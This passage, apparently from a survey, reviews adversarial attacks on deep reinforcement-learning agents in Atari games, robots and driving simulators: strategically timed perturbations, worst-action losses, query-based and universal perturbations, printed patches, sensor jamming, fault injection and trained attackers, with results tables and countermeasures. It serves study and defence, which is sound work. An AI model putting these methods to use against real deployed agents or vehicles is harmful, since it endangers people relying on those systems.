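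The same is true in the racing game Enduro, where, according to *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), steering left or right matters only when a collision is imminent. A driver on an open road with a good score ahead is in a high-value state, but a single wrong turn there does almost no harm. This is why the paper's network estimates the value of a state separately from the relative merits of the actions.

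In some games, though, a low value rules out a large gap. If a game never gives negative rewards, no Q-value can be below zero, so for a greedy agent with correct Q-values the gap V(s) − min Q(s, a) is at most V(s). An attacker in such a game can ignore low-value states, but still needs to find out which high-value states have a large gap. This bound does not hold in Pong, where the agent loses a point when it misses the ball. As the fourth moment in the table shows, a bad move can greatly reduce the agent's expected return even when it already expects to lose.

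Kos and Song's trigger may have worked despite this because their critic's estimate includes points after the current one. An estimate of 1.4 predicts a net gain of more than one point, with later points counting for less. The estimate can stay high throughout a winning rally, including the frames in which the agent has to return the ball. The trigger would then fire in many decisive frames as well as many harmless ones.

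### Aiming at the worst action

A well-timed attack reduces the agent's expected return by the full value gap only if it makes the agent choose its worst action. Lin and colleagues therefore targeted the agent's least preferred action. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) designed a loss function with the same aim, which an attacker can use with a simple gradient step.

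They define the worst action a_w as the one with the lowest Q-value in the true state, and an attack as any perturbation that makes this action more likely. Their loss is the cross-entropy between the agent's action probabilities and a target distribution p:

J(s) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log π(aᵢ | s).

The target distribution puts all its probability on the worst action, so the sum reduces to

J(s) = −log π(a_w | s).

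The logarithm rises with its argument, so the observation that minimises J is the one that makes the worst action most likely.

Huang and colleagues had used a different loss, which only drives down the probability of the agent's preferred action. The probability that this action loses has to go somewhere, but it need not go to the worst action. Take an agent whose Q-values are 0.5 for up, 0 for doing nothing and −0.5 for down, and suppose the attacker can choose between two altered images:

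| Image | Up | Nothing | Down | Greedy choice | Loss if greedy | Loss if sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Up | 0 | 0 |
| Altered, A | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | Nothing | 0.5 | 0.175 |
| Altered, B | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.45 | Down | 1 | 0.30 |

Image A is better for the attacker under Huang and colleagues' loss because it lowers the probability of "up" the most, but it also lowers the probability of "down". Image B does nearly twice as much damage as image A to an agent that samples its actions, and exactly twice as much to a greedy one.

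Pattanaik and colleagues combined their loss with a check on each candidate. At every step, the attacker

1. computes the gradient of J with respect to the observation and scales it to length 1,
2. draws several random step lengths and moves the observation against the gradient by each of them,
3. finds the action that the agent would choose at each altered observation,
4. looks up that action's Q-value in the true state, and keeps the altered observation for which this is lowest.

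With this check, the attacker can predict whether the attack will work, at least as far as the Q-values are accurate. If no candidate produces the worst action, the attacker can use one that produces the second worst. The method has no timing rule, but an attacker could run it inside Lin and colleagues' loop in place of the Carlini–Wagner step.

The experiments used two small control tasks. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and in Mountain Car it rocks an underpowered car up a hill. In both, the observation is a handful of numbers, such as position and speed, so the attacker can't rely on adding up tiny changes over thousands of pixels. Pattanaik and colleagues attacked agents trained with double DQN, a variant of DQN that is less prone to overestimating Q-values. They compared four attacks:

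- their gradient attack with the check;
- random noise with the same check;
- gradient descent over several steps, without the check;
- the attack of Huang and colleagues.

All four attacks reduced the agents' reward. The gradient attack did the most damage, followed by random noise with the check. The two attacks without the check did the least.

This ranking suggests that the check contributed more than the new loss, since random noise, which does not use the loss, beat several steps of gradient descent on it. CartPole provides stronger evidence. It has only two actions, so lowering the probability of the best one is the same as raising the probability of the worst, and both losses push the observation in the same direction. Any advantage over the attack of Huang and colleagues in CartPole must therefore come from something else, such as the check or the different way of limiting the perturbation's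 size. Mountain Car has three actions, so the loss could make a difference there, but the experiment did not test it separately.

Pattanaik and colleagues also attacked agents that estimated their Q-values with radial basis functions, which are much simpler than a deep network. These agents withstood the attacks better. They suggest this is because a deep network's output consists of many linear pieces and can change abruptly between nearby observations, whereas radial basis functions interpolate smoothly. If this is right, the double DQN agents were fragile because of how their networks represented the Q-values, not because the tasks left little room for error.

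Pattanaik and colleagues also used the attack to train agents. They continued training already trained agents while the attacker altered their observations, then compared them with agents that had trained normally for the same number of steps, averaging 100 episodes for each setting over four random seeds. The agents trained under attack performed better when the physics of the task changed, for example when the cart was heavier or the pole longer. The improvement also appeared in Hopper and Half-Cheetah, two simulated walking tasks with continuous actions. These tests changed the physics but not the observations, so they do not measure how well the retrained agents would resist another attack.

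## What must the attacker know and control?

In the attack of Lin and colleagues, the attacker must be able to read the agent's Q-values or action probabilities at every step to apply the timing rule, and must have the network's weights to compute gradients through it. The attacker must also be able to replace the images the agent receives and finish the computation before the agent acts. Later attacks do not need all of these abilities, but they usually do less damage or take more preparation.

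### Querying the agent instead of reading its network

In *Minimalistic Attacks*, the attacker can show the agent any image and see the resulting action probabilities, but cannot look inside the network. The trigger is the entropy of those probabilities, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

ζ(s) = −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s) / log K,

where K is the number of actions. The entropy is near 0 when the agent puts almost all its probability on one action and 1 when it spreads the probability evenly. The attacker intervenes when ζ(s) falls below a threshold. Like the preference score, this is only a stand-in for the value gap. Suppose five of six actions are equally good and the sixth loses the game. An agent that gives each good action a probability of 0.2 has an entropy of 0.90, so the attacker would probably leave it alone.

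An attacker without gradients searches for a perturbation with a genetic algorithm. The search starts from ten random candidates, each a short list of pixels and the changes to make to them. It keeps the best two, produces new candidates by mixing and randomly altering the old ones, and repeats. A candidate's score is the highest probability of any other action minus the probability of the action the agent originally preferred. The search stops when a score is positive, which means a greedy agent would change its action, or after 400 queries. It accepts any change of action, so the new action may not be the worst one. It tightly limits how many pixels change but not how much each one changes.

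*Minimalistic Attacks* tested this on six Atari games, with agents trained by four different methods. Changing a single pixel in each attacked frame cut the scores of all four Breakout agents by more than half. That test used the average entropy as its threshold, so the attacker probably intervened often. With a stricter threshold, the attacker changed one pixel in an average of six frames per game, about 1% of the 535 frames, and the DQN agent's score fell from 224 to 13.7. A Breakout player has five lives and loses one with each missed ball, so six frames is little more than one per life.

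The attack needs many queries. If the agent makes 15 choices a second, the attacker may need 400 queries within 67 milliseconds. These have to go to a copy of the agent, because the one playing the game acts on every input it receives. Starting the search from the last successful perturbation made it much faster, and sometimes the old perturbation worked unchanged. *Minimalistic Attacks* also points to medical treatment, where a delay between taking an image and acting on it could give an attacker more time.

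Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used queries to estimate the gradient itself. Their attacker raises and lowers one pixel by a small amount h and compares the loss J at the two altered images:

∂J/∂xᵢ ≈ [J(x + h eᵢ) − J(x − h eᵢ)] / 2h,

where eᵢ is an image that is 1 at pixel i and 0 everywhere else. This method of finite differences takes two queries per pixel, or 14,112 for one image of 84 by 84 pixels. Pan and colleagues reduced this to between about 1,200 and 6,000 by testing some pixels at random and then exploring the neighbours of those with a steep slope.

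That is still too many to repeat on every frame, so the attacker prepares one perturbation and reuses it. From the first 60 frames, the attacker picks the 12 whose Q-values have the highest variance and averages the estimated gradients over them to build the perturbation. The attacker then adds it to every later frame, regardless of that frame's Q-values.

In TORCS, a driving simulator, the DQN agent's reward over the first 500 frames was as follows, with a limit of 0.05 per pixel:

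| Attack | Reward |
|---|---|
| None | 571.4 |
| FGSM on every frame, using the weights | 5.8 |
| Finite differences on every frame | 11.9 |
| One perturbation, from all of the first 60 frames | 27.4 |
| One perturbation, from the 12 frames with the highest variance | 30.3 |
| One perturbation, from the 12 frames with the lowest variance | 302.5 |
| Random noise after the first 60 frames | 604.2 |

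Choosing frames by variance cut the number of queries by four fifths and did almost as much damage. It worked less well when the attacker had only ten frames to choose from. A perturbation computed from the two frames with the highest variance left the agent with a reward of 401, while one computed from all ten reduced it to 9.4.

The variance usually rises with the value gap, but the two can rank states differently. For example, Q-values of 1, 1, −1 and −1 have a higher variance than 1.2, 0, 0 and −1.2 but a smaller value gap.

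An attacker who can't query the agent can train a substitute and build perturbations against it, but Yu and Sun (2022) argue in *Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning* that these do not always fool the target. They instead train the attacker by reinforcement learning, using the negative of the target's reward. The attacker encodes each image as a short list of numbers, shifts them, and uses a second network to turn the result back into a realistic image. It needs no weights or gradients from the target, but training it requires knowing which action the target ranks last.

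### Preparing the perturbation in advance

The universal perturbations of Tekgul and colleagues are fast enough for live play because the attacker computes them beforehand. The attacker copies the network's weights and records one game, then applies a softmax to the Q-values in each recorded state and keeps the states where the resulting probabilities have at least average variance. This selection rule is adapted from Lin and colleagues.

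The attacker then goes through these states repeatedly. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change the agent's action, the attacker adds the smallest extra change that succeeds and trims the result to the pixel limit. The search ends when the perturbation works in 95% of the states. For a DQN agent playing Pong, the search took 36 seconds on average. A version that adds the same pattern to all four images in the agent's input took 138 seconds.

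Tekgul and colleagues tested Pong, Breakout and Freeway with three training methods. With the perturbation limited to 0.004, about one brightness step, the first version cut the return by more than half in all nine cases. At 0.01 it wiped out performance for all but one Freeway agent. A fresh FGSM perturbation for each state generally did more damage at small limits. They also timed a form of Pan and colleagues' attack that uses gradients directly. It took 5.3 seconds in the middle of a Pong game, so the attacker had to pause the game or deliver the perturbation about 100 choices late.

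Preparing the perturbation in advance also lets the attacker alter each image as it arrives, so the agent stores the altered version and the attacker doesn't need to change its memory. This is harder in a timed attack, because the agent may already have stored three of its four input images unaltered by the time the trigger fires. The attacker would have to predict the decisive moment and start a few frames early, or rely on altering only the newest image.

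Attacking continuously can also expose the attacker, because it disturbs the normal order of the agent's actions. Tekgul and colleagues built a detector that learns how often each action follows another and raises an alarm when a game departs too far from this pattern. In Pong it detected all five attacks they tried, without false alarms. It did worse in Breakout, where attacked games often ended before it had recorded enough actions. They acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the detector could avoid it by intervening less often, but they expect this to reduce the damage. A value-gap attack is designed to limit that reduction, but they did not test one.

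### Changing the scene or jamming the sensors

An attacker who cannot alter the images inside the agent's computer may still be able to alter what is in front of its camera. Pan and colleagues tried this on Vector, a small toy robot controlled by a DQN agent that could drive forward, turn left or turn right. The agent earned 3 points for moving forward and lost 10 for hitting anything. The researchers computed a patch to make the robot choose the action it ranked worst, printed it, and placed it in the robot's view. To allow for inaccurate colours and placement, they optimised the patch over many random crops, rotations, and changes in brightness and contrast.

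With the patch directly in front, the attack succeeded at 50% of 50 viewing angles when the patch was built from queries and at 55% when it was built using the weights. With the patch off to one side, or higher or lower, success fell to between 29% and 48%. The main results do not include a test with an ordinary picture in the same place, so some of these wrong actions may have happened because the robot saw something unfamiliar.

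Attackers have similar opportunities in larger scenes. *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns* (2021) describes earlier attacks that misled driving systems with advertising boards and patterns painted on the road, and presents one that uses an object fixed to the ground. The object influences the agent only while it is in view, so an attacker could time the attack by placing the object where a wrong turn would be dangerous, such as just before a sharp bend.

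Jamming a sensor takes less precision. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced Adversarial Strategically-Timed Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cite an earlier demonstration that attackers could disrupt the radar, ultrasonic sensors and cameras of a Tesla Model S. They simulated three kinds of interference: setting the whole observation to zero, blurring it with a Gaussian filter, and adding an FGSM perturbation with a limit of 0.3. They compared several ways of timing it on a robot arm, a vehicle that collects yellow bananas and avoids blue ones, and a simulated self-driving car. These are the average rewards over ten runs with each kind of interference:

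| Task and agent | No attack | Random timing | Rule of Lin and colleagues | Weighted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, DQN | 30.2 | 22.8 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Robot arm, A3C | 30.1 | 23.2 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Bananas, DQN | 12.1 | 10.8 | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Bananas, A3C | 12.1 | 9.6 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Car, DQN | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Car, A3C | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Yang and colleagues introduced the weighted rule, which adds a weight for each action to Lin and colleagues' score and updates the weights during the episode. They also trained an attacker that learns when to attack without access to the network, and it did about as much damage as the unweighted rule.

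This experiment includes the comparison with random timing that Lin and colleagues left out, and Lin and colleagues' rule did more damage than random timing in all six cases. It is unclear how much of the difference came from timing, because Yang and colleagues capped the random attacker at 40 interventions per episode but do not report how often the other attackers intervened. With a threshold of only 0.3, the two rules may have triggered more interventions than the random attacker made.

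The averages also combine crude interference with a perturbation that requires the network's weights, so they do not show how well blanking works alone. A greedy agent always responds to an all-zero observation with the same action, which in some critical states will be harmless or even correct. An attacker who can only blank the sensor therefore cannot count on making the agent lose the full difference in value between its best and worst actions.

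### Forcing the action on a real device

An action override gives the attacker full control over which action the agent takes, but requires access to the agent's software or hardware. Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, gained this control by briefly disturbing the power supply or clock signal of a microcontroller while it ran the agent. Their first agent stored its Q-values in a table and moved around Frozen Lake, a grid of 16 squares with holes to avoid.

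Some voltage faults made the agent choose "up" regardless of its Q-values. Slooff and colleagues examined 37 faults closely in three states. Nine of them produced "up" in at least 92% of the attempts that did not crash the device, and three of those did so in all 20 attempts in each state. Clock faults could also change the action and were more repeatable. The stored Q-values stayed intact, so the agent returned to normal afterwards. When a small neural network replaced the table, faults still changed the action, but in fewer than 3% of trials overall.

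In a more realistic task, a simulated traffic-light controller chose between two signal phases, and Slooff and colleagues found no voltage fault that reliably switched its choice. In one sweep, they made 4,520 attempts in each of two states. None changed the action, and at least 99% crashed the device. They suggest that choosing between two actions involves only one comparison, so any fault strong enough to disturb it may halt the program. They did not try clock faults on this controller.

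The controller was more vulnerable while learning. A single fault that wrote an infinite value into its table raised the total waiting time from about 133 seconds to about 19,500, and the controller did not recover in the remaining episodes. An attacker who can cause such a fault does not need to time later interventions.

Clock faults could also undermine a defence based on random action choice. If they hit the step where an ε-greedy agent decides whether to explore, they could make it always explore or always act greedily.

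As a countermeasure, Slooff and colleagues kept three copies of the table and used a majority vote among them. In the traffic task, 72 of 200 attempts corrupted an update, and the vote corrected all 72. The other 128 attempts halted the device. Voting offers less protection for the choice of action, because the code that counts the votes runs only once. In Frozen Lake, voltage faults still changed the action, though less consistently and with more crashes. A variant of Q-learning designed to cope with an uncertain environment gave no protection against the faults.

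The value gap did not trigger any of these faults. The test device signalled when the targeted computation began, which an ordinary device would not do. To mount a value-gap attack this way, the attacker would have to synchronise each fault with the computation and know which states were critical.

### What a defender can hide or protect

Keeping the weights secret prevents an attacker from computing gradients or universal perturbations directly, but it helps little if the attacker can train a similar agent on the same task. In TORCS, Pan and colleagues cut the reward from 571 to 45 with perturbations from a substitute network, and to 5.8 with perturbations from the real weights. In Pong, both attacks lowered the score from 6 to −14.

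A defender can also reveal only the chosen action. The attacker then loses the entropy trigger, the scores that guide the genetic search, and the probabilities from which Pan and colleagues estimate gradients. Yu and Sun's attacker could no longer read off the target's worst action. Limiting queries would hinder the searches further, but the defender cannot limit customers who have their own copy of the agent. Neither measure stops an attacker who uses a substitute, or Yang and colleagues' learned attacker, which needs only the states, actions and rewards.

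Securing the connection between camera and network blocks perturbations that exist only in the digital input, including those too faint for a screen to display. Printed patches and jamming still work because they act on the scene or the sensor. Restricting physical access to the processor makes hardware faults much harder to cause, but an attacker outside the device can still change what the camera records.

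The timing of critical moments is harder to conceal. Anyone watching Pong can see when the ball is about to reach the paddle. In less obvious tasks, an attacker could estimate the value gap with their own agent, as Torrey and Taylor's teacher used its own Q-values to decide when to advise a different agent. The estimate would be less accurate if the two agents had learned to play differently, but the attacker could make it even if the target's Q-values were hidden.

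## When does the value gap pick the wrong moment, and what times attacks better?

Even an attacker who knows every Q-value exactly can attack at the wrong moments, because the value gap measures the damage from one intervention followed by none. When harm builds up only over several interventions, the gap may be small when the attacker has to begin.

### Three steps from a cliff

Suppose an agent stands three steps from the edge of a cliff. It can move away, which ends the episode, or take a step towards the edge. Moving away earns 1.0 from a distance of three steps, 0.9 from two and 0.8 from one. A third step towards the edge takes the agent over it and costs 10. Later rewards count in full, and the agent is greedy with correct Q-values:

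| Distance | Q-value of moving away | Q-value of a step towards the edge | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | −10 | 10.8 |

At distance 3, a step towards the edge reduces the return by only 0.1, because the agent would turn back immediately afterwards. An attacker with a threshold of 0.5 therefore does nothing, and the agent leaves with a return of 1.0. The attacker never encounters the gap of 10.8, because the agent never goes near the edge by itself. Yet three forced steps would have reduced the return from 1.0 to −10, a loss of 11. By the performance difference lemma, the three gaps add up to this loss. The attacker misses this opportunity because it compares each gap with the threshold separately.

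A threshold below 0.1 would trigger all three interventions, but also one in every harmless state with a gap of 0.1. If the agent passed through 50 such states before reaching the cliff, the attacker would intervene 53 times, and the first 50 interventions would add only 5 points of damage.

The value gap can also make an attacker strike too early. Suppose an agent passes junction A and then junction B. A wrong turn at A ends the episode with a reward of 0.4, a wrong turn at B gives a reward of −5, and two right turns earn 1. The value gap is therefore 0.6 at A and 6 at B. With a threshold of 0.5, the attacker forces a wrong turn at A and lowers the agent's reward by 0.6, when waiting for B would have lowered it by 6. A threshold of 1 would avoid this mistake, but the cliff requires one below 0.1, so no single threshold works for both cases.

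### A price for each intervention

An attacker can avoid both mistakes by planning ahead and weighing the damage against the cost of intervening. Suppose each intervention has a price λ, measured in the same units as the return. The price might represent the risk of being caught. The attacker then tries to minimise

agent's return + λ × number of interventions.

Let W(s) be the lowest expected value of this sum that the attacker can achieve from state s on. If the agent takes action a in state s, and the attacker does as well as possible afterwards, the expected sum is

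Q_W(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[W(s′)],

where r(s, a) is the expected reward and s′ is the next state. (The discount γ applies to later prices as well as later rewards.)

In each state the attacker compares two options. Leaving the agent alone gives an expected sum of Σₐ π(a | s) Q_W(s, a), because the agent then follows its own policy. Forcing the worst action gives minₐ Q_W(s, a) + λ. Intervening is better when

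Σₐ π(a | s) Q_W(s, a) − minₐ Q_W(s, a) > λ.

The best attacker therefore attacks when the value gap exceeds λ, the penalty for each attack, provided that the gap is computed from values that account for the attacker's future attacks (Q_W). If no later attack would be worth the penalty, Q_W equals the ordinary Q-value. For a greedy agent with correct Q-values, the rule then reduces to comparing the ordinary value gap with a threshold β = λ.

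To apply the rule to the cliff with a price of 1, the attacker works backwards from the edge. At distance 1, forcing the last step gives −10 + 1 = −9, which is far below the 0.8 that the agent would otherwise earn. A step from distance 2 towards the edge is therefore worth −9 instead of 0.8, and the same reasoning applies one step further back:

| Distance | Q_W of moving away | Q_W of a step towards the edge | Ordinary gap | Gap with future attacks | W |
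|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −10 | 10.8 | 10.8 | −9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −9 | 0.1 | 9.9 | −8 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −8 | 0.1 | 9.0 | −7 |

All three gaps now exceed the penalty for each intervention, so the attacker intervenes at every step. The agent loses 11 and the attacker's penalties total 3, for a net gain of 8. With a penalty of 4, three interventions would add up to 12 in penalties and the agent would still lose only 11, so the attacker is correct to follow the rule and not begin. But if the agent reached distance 2 by accident, the remaining two interventions would be worthwhile.

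The left side of the rule uses the Q_W of the action the agent would choose, which need not be the highest Q_W in the state. At junction A, with an attack penalty of 1, the correct turn has a Q_W of −5 + 1 = −4 because it takes the agent to B, while the wrong turn has a Q_W of 0.4. Lower values are better for the attacker, and the agent already chooses the correct turn, so the gap is zero and the attacker waits. An attacker who subtracted the lowest Q_W from the highest would get 4.4 and intervene too early.

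An attacker with a fixed number of interventions, rather than a penalty for each one, must also track how many remain. At the cliff, one intervention lowers the agent's return by 0.1, two lower it by 0.2 and three lower it by 11, so using two there achieves almost nothing unless a third is available.

Finding Q_W is much harder than reading ordinary Q-values from an agent's network. The attacker needs to know what happens after a series of wrong actions, and can learn this from a model that predicts the environment or from practice.

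### Planning with a predicted future

Sun and colleagues took the first approach. They trained a network to predict the next state from the current state and action, using about 20 million frames. For the Atari games, it predicted the contents of the console's memory instead of the screen. At each step, their attacker

1. predicts where the agent will be M steps later if left alone,
2. predicts where it will be after every possible sequence of N forced actions, with the agent acting normally for any remaining steps,
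3. measures how far each outcome departs from the normal one, and carries out a sequence whose departure exceeds a threshold Δ.

This is called the critical point attack. With N = 3 the search would find the cliff, but with N = 2 it would find only a loss of 0.2. The number of action sequences to search grows quickly with N. With six possible actions, it rises from 36 at N = 2 to about 60 million at N = 10.

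The attacker has to design the measure of departure for each task. In Pong and Breakout, Sun and colleagues multiplied the distance between paddle and ball by the probability that the ball would get past. In the driving simulator TORCS, they used the car's distance from the centre of the road. They had also tried predicted rewards, but these became inaccurate over longer predictions. The attacker still has to tune the threshold, Δ. If it is too low, the attacker acts on weak opportunities, and if it is too high, suitable moments become hard to find.

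They compared this attack with the strategically-timed attack of Lin and colleagues, and with an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. These are the numbers of interventions that each needed to ruin the agent's performance:

| Task | Strategically-timed attack | Planning | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Breakout | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Driving | about 80 of 400 steps | 1 | not tested |

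The Atari counts appear to cover a single point or life. Six interventions made up 9% of the steps in Pong, so there were about 67 steps, far fewer than in a whole game.

The saving was modest in the Atari games, where the preference score and the planner's measure rose and fell at similar times. The agent loses a point almost immediately when it misses a ball, so its preference for one action is a good guide to the danger. In driving, the planner tended to strike near a corner, between steps 105 and 135, where the car was already unstable, while the strategically-timed attack tended to strike on a straight stretch, between steps 65 and 95. Sun and colleagues explain that the agent could earn more reward on the straight, which strengthened its preference even though those steps were not critical.

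The driving result is stronger evidence against the preference score than against the value gap. Sun and colleagues trained a separate A3C agent with seven steering choices for this comparison, because the score requires discrete actions. An A3C network does not output Q-values, so the value gap could not be read from it directly. One wrong turn on a straight road probably does little harm if the agent corrects it at the next step, so the true value gap there may well have been small. At the cliff, by contrast, the ordinary value gap fails even when every Q-value is correct.

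Planning also makes errors when its predictions are wrong. On the main driving agent, which could choose any steering angle, the planner considered 200 angles at each step and looked three steps ahead. It identified the critical moments with 81.5% accuracy.

### Wrong Q-values for bad actions

Adversarial training, in which an agent learns while an attacker alters its observations, can make the value gap unreliable. Korkmaz (2021), in *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function for Non-Optimal Actions in Adversarially Trained Deep Neural Policies*, found that adversarially trained agents misjudged the Q-values of non-optimal actions more than ordinary agents did. Such an agent can still play well, because greedy selection only requires the best action to have the highest estimated Q-value, but the gap also depends on the estimate for the worst action.

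Suppose the true Q-values of three actions are 0.9, −0.2 and −0.8, but the network estimates them as 0.9, −0.6 and −0.1. The agent still chooses the best action. An attacker who uses the network's estimates calculates a gap of 1.5 when the true gap is 1.7, and then forces the second action instead of the third. The agent loses 1.1, about two thirds of the 1.7 it would have lost with the third action. In other states, similar errors could make the estimated gap much too large, and the attacker would waste an intervention.

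These errors mislead an attacker who relies on the agent's own estimates, but they do not protect against an attacker who learns from the rewards the agent actually loses, because that attacker does not need the estimates.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

To the attacker, a trained agent with fixed weights is part of the environment. Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, therefore treated the attack as a reinforcement-learning problem. The attacker sees the true state s, and its action is the altered observation s̄ that it shows the agent. The agent responds to s̄, the environment moves to its next state, and the attacker receives the negative of the agent's reward.

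Let χ be the attacker's rule for altering observations, and π∘χ the way the agent behaves under that rule. For an agent with a deterministic policy, Russo and Proutiere showed that

Q^χ(s, s̄) = −Q^{π∘χ}(s, π(s̄)).

The left side is the attacker's Q-value for showing s̄, and the right side is the agent's Q-value for the action it then takes, assuming the attack continues afterwards. The attacker should therefore judge actions by their value under continued attack, as in the rule for the cliff. Russo and Proutiere do not penalise interventions, so their attacker may alter every observation.

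An attacker who knows the environment and the agent's policy can calculate the best attack directly. Otherwise, the attacker can learn it by observing states and rewards, without access to the agent's network. At the cliff, an untrained attacker that forced wrong steps at random would sometimes send the agent over the edge, and training would gradually pass the value of that outcome back to distances 2 and 3. Long sequences are much harder to discover. An attacker that intervenes with probability one half at each step makes three interventions in a row one time in eight, but 20 in a row only about once in a million attempts.

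Russo and Proutiere compared their trained attacker with the gradient attack of Pattanaik and colleagues, limiting the perturbation to 0.05 for both. In CartPole, the trained attacker reduced the reward of DQN agents by an average of 16.8%, compared with 5.3% for the gradient attack. In Mountain Car, the figures were 28.5% and 14.5%. For Pong, they reduced the screen to four numbers for the positions of the ball and the two paddles, and let the attacker change one of these numbers by one pixel. After 500 episodes of training, the attacker brought a perfect agent close to the lowest possible score.

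The preference score was still useful as a guide during training. In one version, the attacker sometimes explored by pushing the agent towards its least preferred action, and pushed harder when the preference score was high. In Mountain Car, where the agent loses a point for every step, its average score was −103 without an attack and −135 under the gradient attack. The trained attacker reduced it to −163 with ordinary exploration and to −174 with guided exploration. Scores varied by about 30 points between episodes, and the benefit depended heavily on the settings.

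Learning to choose among all possible images is difficult when each has thousands of pixels. The PA-AD method from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* splits the work between two parts. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, decides how the agent's behaviour should change. For a greedy agent, it names the action the agent should take. An "actor" then uses gradients through the agent's network to search for an image within the pixel limit that produces this change. In a six-action game, the director therefore chooses among six options instead of all possible images. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* proves that the best possible director yields the strongest possible observation attack if the actor always solves its part exactly, though in practice both parts are approximate.

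The average scores of DQN agents over 1,000 episodes show how much planning can add, even with tiny perturbations:

| Game | Pixel limit | No attack | Make the preferred action less likely | Aim for the lowest Q-value | Train directly on images | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | 14 | 20 | −21 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 88 | 94 | 19 |
| Road Runner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
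| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 15 | 34 | 9 |

Training directly on images hardly worked with the same number of training steps. In three of the four games, aiming for the action with the lowest Q-value did less damage than discouraging the preferred action. Under such tight limits, the attacker may often be unable to make the network choose its worst action, and then the attempt achieves nothing. PA-AD can learn to aim for a harmful action that it can make the network choose.

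PA-AD attacks at every step, so its results show better aim rather than better timing. To learn timing as well, an attacker must be able to do nothing and have a reason to. At each step, the trained attacker of Sun and colleagues outputs an action to force and a number that triggers an intervention when it exceeds 0.5. A cap on interventions forces it to be selective. Unlike their planner, it needs no measure designed for each task. It also works with continuous actions, for which the preference score cannot be calculated. In four simulated control tasks, it needed one to five interventions to reduce the agent's reward significantly.

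*Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* trains a DQN attacker to choose only between attacking and waiting, while a separate method such as FGSM or PGD computes the perturbation. The attacker's reward rises with the share of interventions that change the agent's action and with the share of the score that the agent has lost, and it falls with the attack rate. In Pong, with PGD perturbations, the trained attacker scored 0.98 on this combined measure, compared with 0.87 for the strategically-timed attack and 0.81 for attacks distributed uniformly over the game. With FGSM, the strategically-timed attack scored slightly higher than the trained attacker, 0.86 to 0.85. The trained attacker did better in the other four games with both kinds of perturbation, but it was trained on the same measure used for the comparison.

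The learned timing did not carry over well to other games. An attacker trained on Seaquest scored 0.04 against the Pong agent, and one trained on Pong scored 0.47 in Boxing, about half the score of an attacker trained on Boxing. A value-gap attack needs no such training, although its threshold still has to suit the game. For an attacker with one opportunity and no simulator to practise in, avoiding the training may matter more than needing a few fewer interventions.

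### Methods from 2025 and 2026

The Wolfpack attack extends the value gap to a series of interventions. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed it for teams of agents that cooperate in small battles in the video game StarCraft II. The attacker overrides the action of one randomly chosen team member, then spends the next three steps overriding the actions of the teammates most likely to help that member. Each time, it picks the action that most reduces the team's joint Q-value.

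To decide when to begin, a network predicts how the battle would unfold under attack. The attacker adds up the expected losses over all four steps:

ΔQ_total(t) = ΔQ(t) + ΔQ(t+1) + ΔQ(t+2) + ΔQ(t+3),

where each ΔQ is the joint Q-value of the team's intended actions minus that of the actions after the override. The attacker compares this total for the next 20 possible starting times and is most likely to begin at the one with the highest total. At the cliff, a sum over three steps would be 11 at distance 3, so the attacker would know to begin there. A sum over two steps would be only 0.2, so the window has to be long enough to reach the serious harm.

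Across six battles, the attack reduced an ordinary team's average win rate from 98.7% to 39.4%. An earlier attack on single team members reduced it to 69.6%, and random interference reduced it to 78.6%. These figures reflect the choice of victims as well as the timing. In two of the battles, the researchers replaced only the timing rule with a random choice of steps, keeping the number of interventions the same, and the attack became weaker. This is more direct evidence that good timing helps than the original comparison between the strategically-timed and uniform attacks.

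*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can only act as another player in the victim's environment and cannot change the victim's observations or actions. In one example, two simulated humanoids try to push each other out of a ring. A language model writes several reward functions for training the attacker, such as one with a bonus for unbalancing the opponent. A second language model compares the training results and selects the best one.

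A separately trained network, not the language models, identifies the critical moments. In each state, it decides whether to keep the victim's action or replace it with a random one, and it learns to reduce the victim's return as much as possible while keeping the number of replacements between two limits. In the states it selects as critical, the attacker earns extra reward for causing large changes in the victim's behaviour through small changes in what the victim sees. Because the network learns from the combined effect of all the replacements on the return, it can in principle discover a danger that builds up over several steps. But random replacement will tend to miss states in which only one of many actions is disastrous. Jiang and colleagues report that their method has higher success rates than earlier methods for training hostile players.

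Two other recent attacks also learn from long-term damage, but neither has a rule for when to intervene. STAR, from *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025), selects which parts of an observation to alter. The victims were two simulated four-legged robots, whose observations consist of measurements such as body height, joint angles and speeds. At each step, a trained network directs most of the perturbation to the measurements that matter most in the current state. With the same limit on the perturbation, STAR reduced the robots' rewards by 33.9% and 45.4%, while the next best attack, a variant of FGSM, reduced them by 28.4% and 38.2%. An attacker could add a timing rule to STAR, since choosing what to alter is separate from choosing when to alter it.

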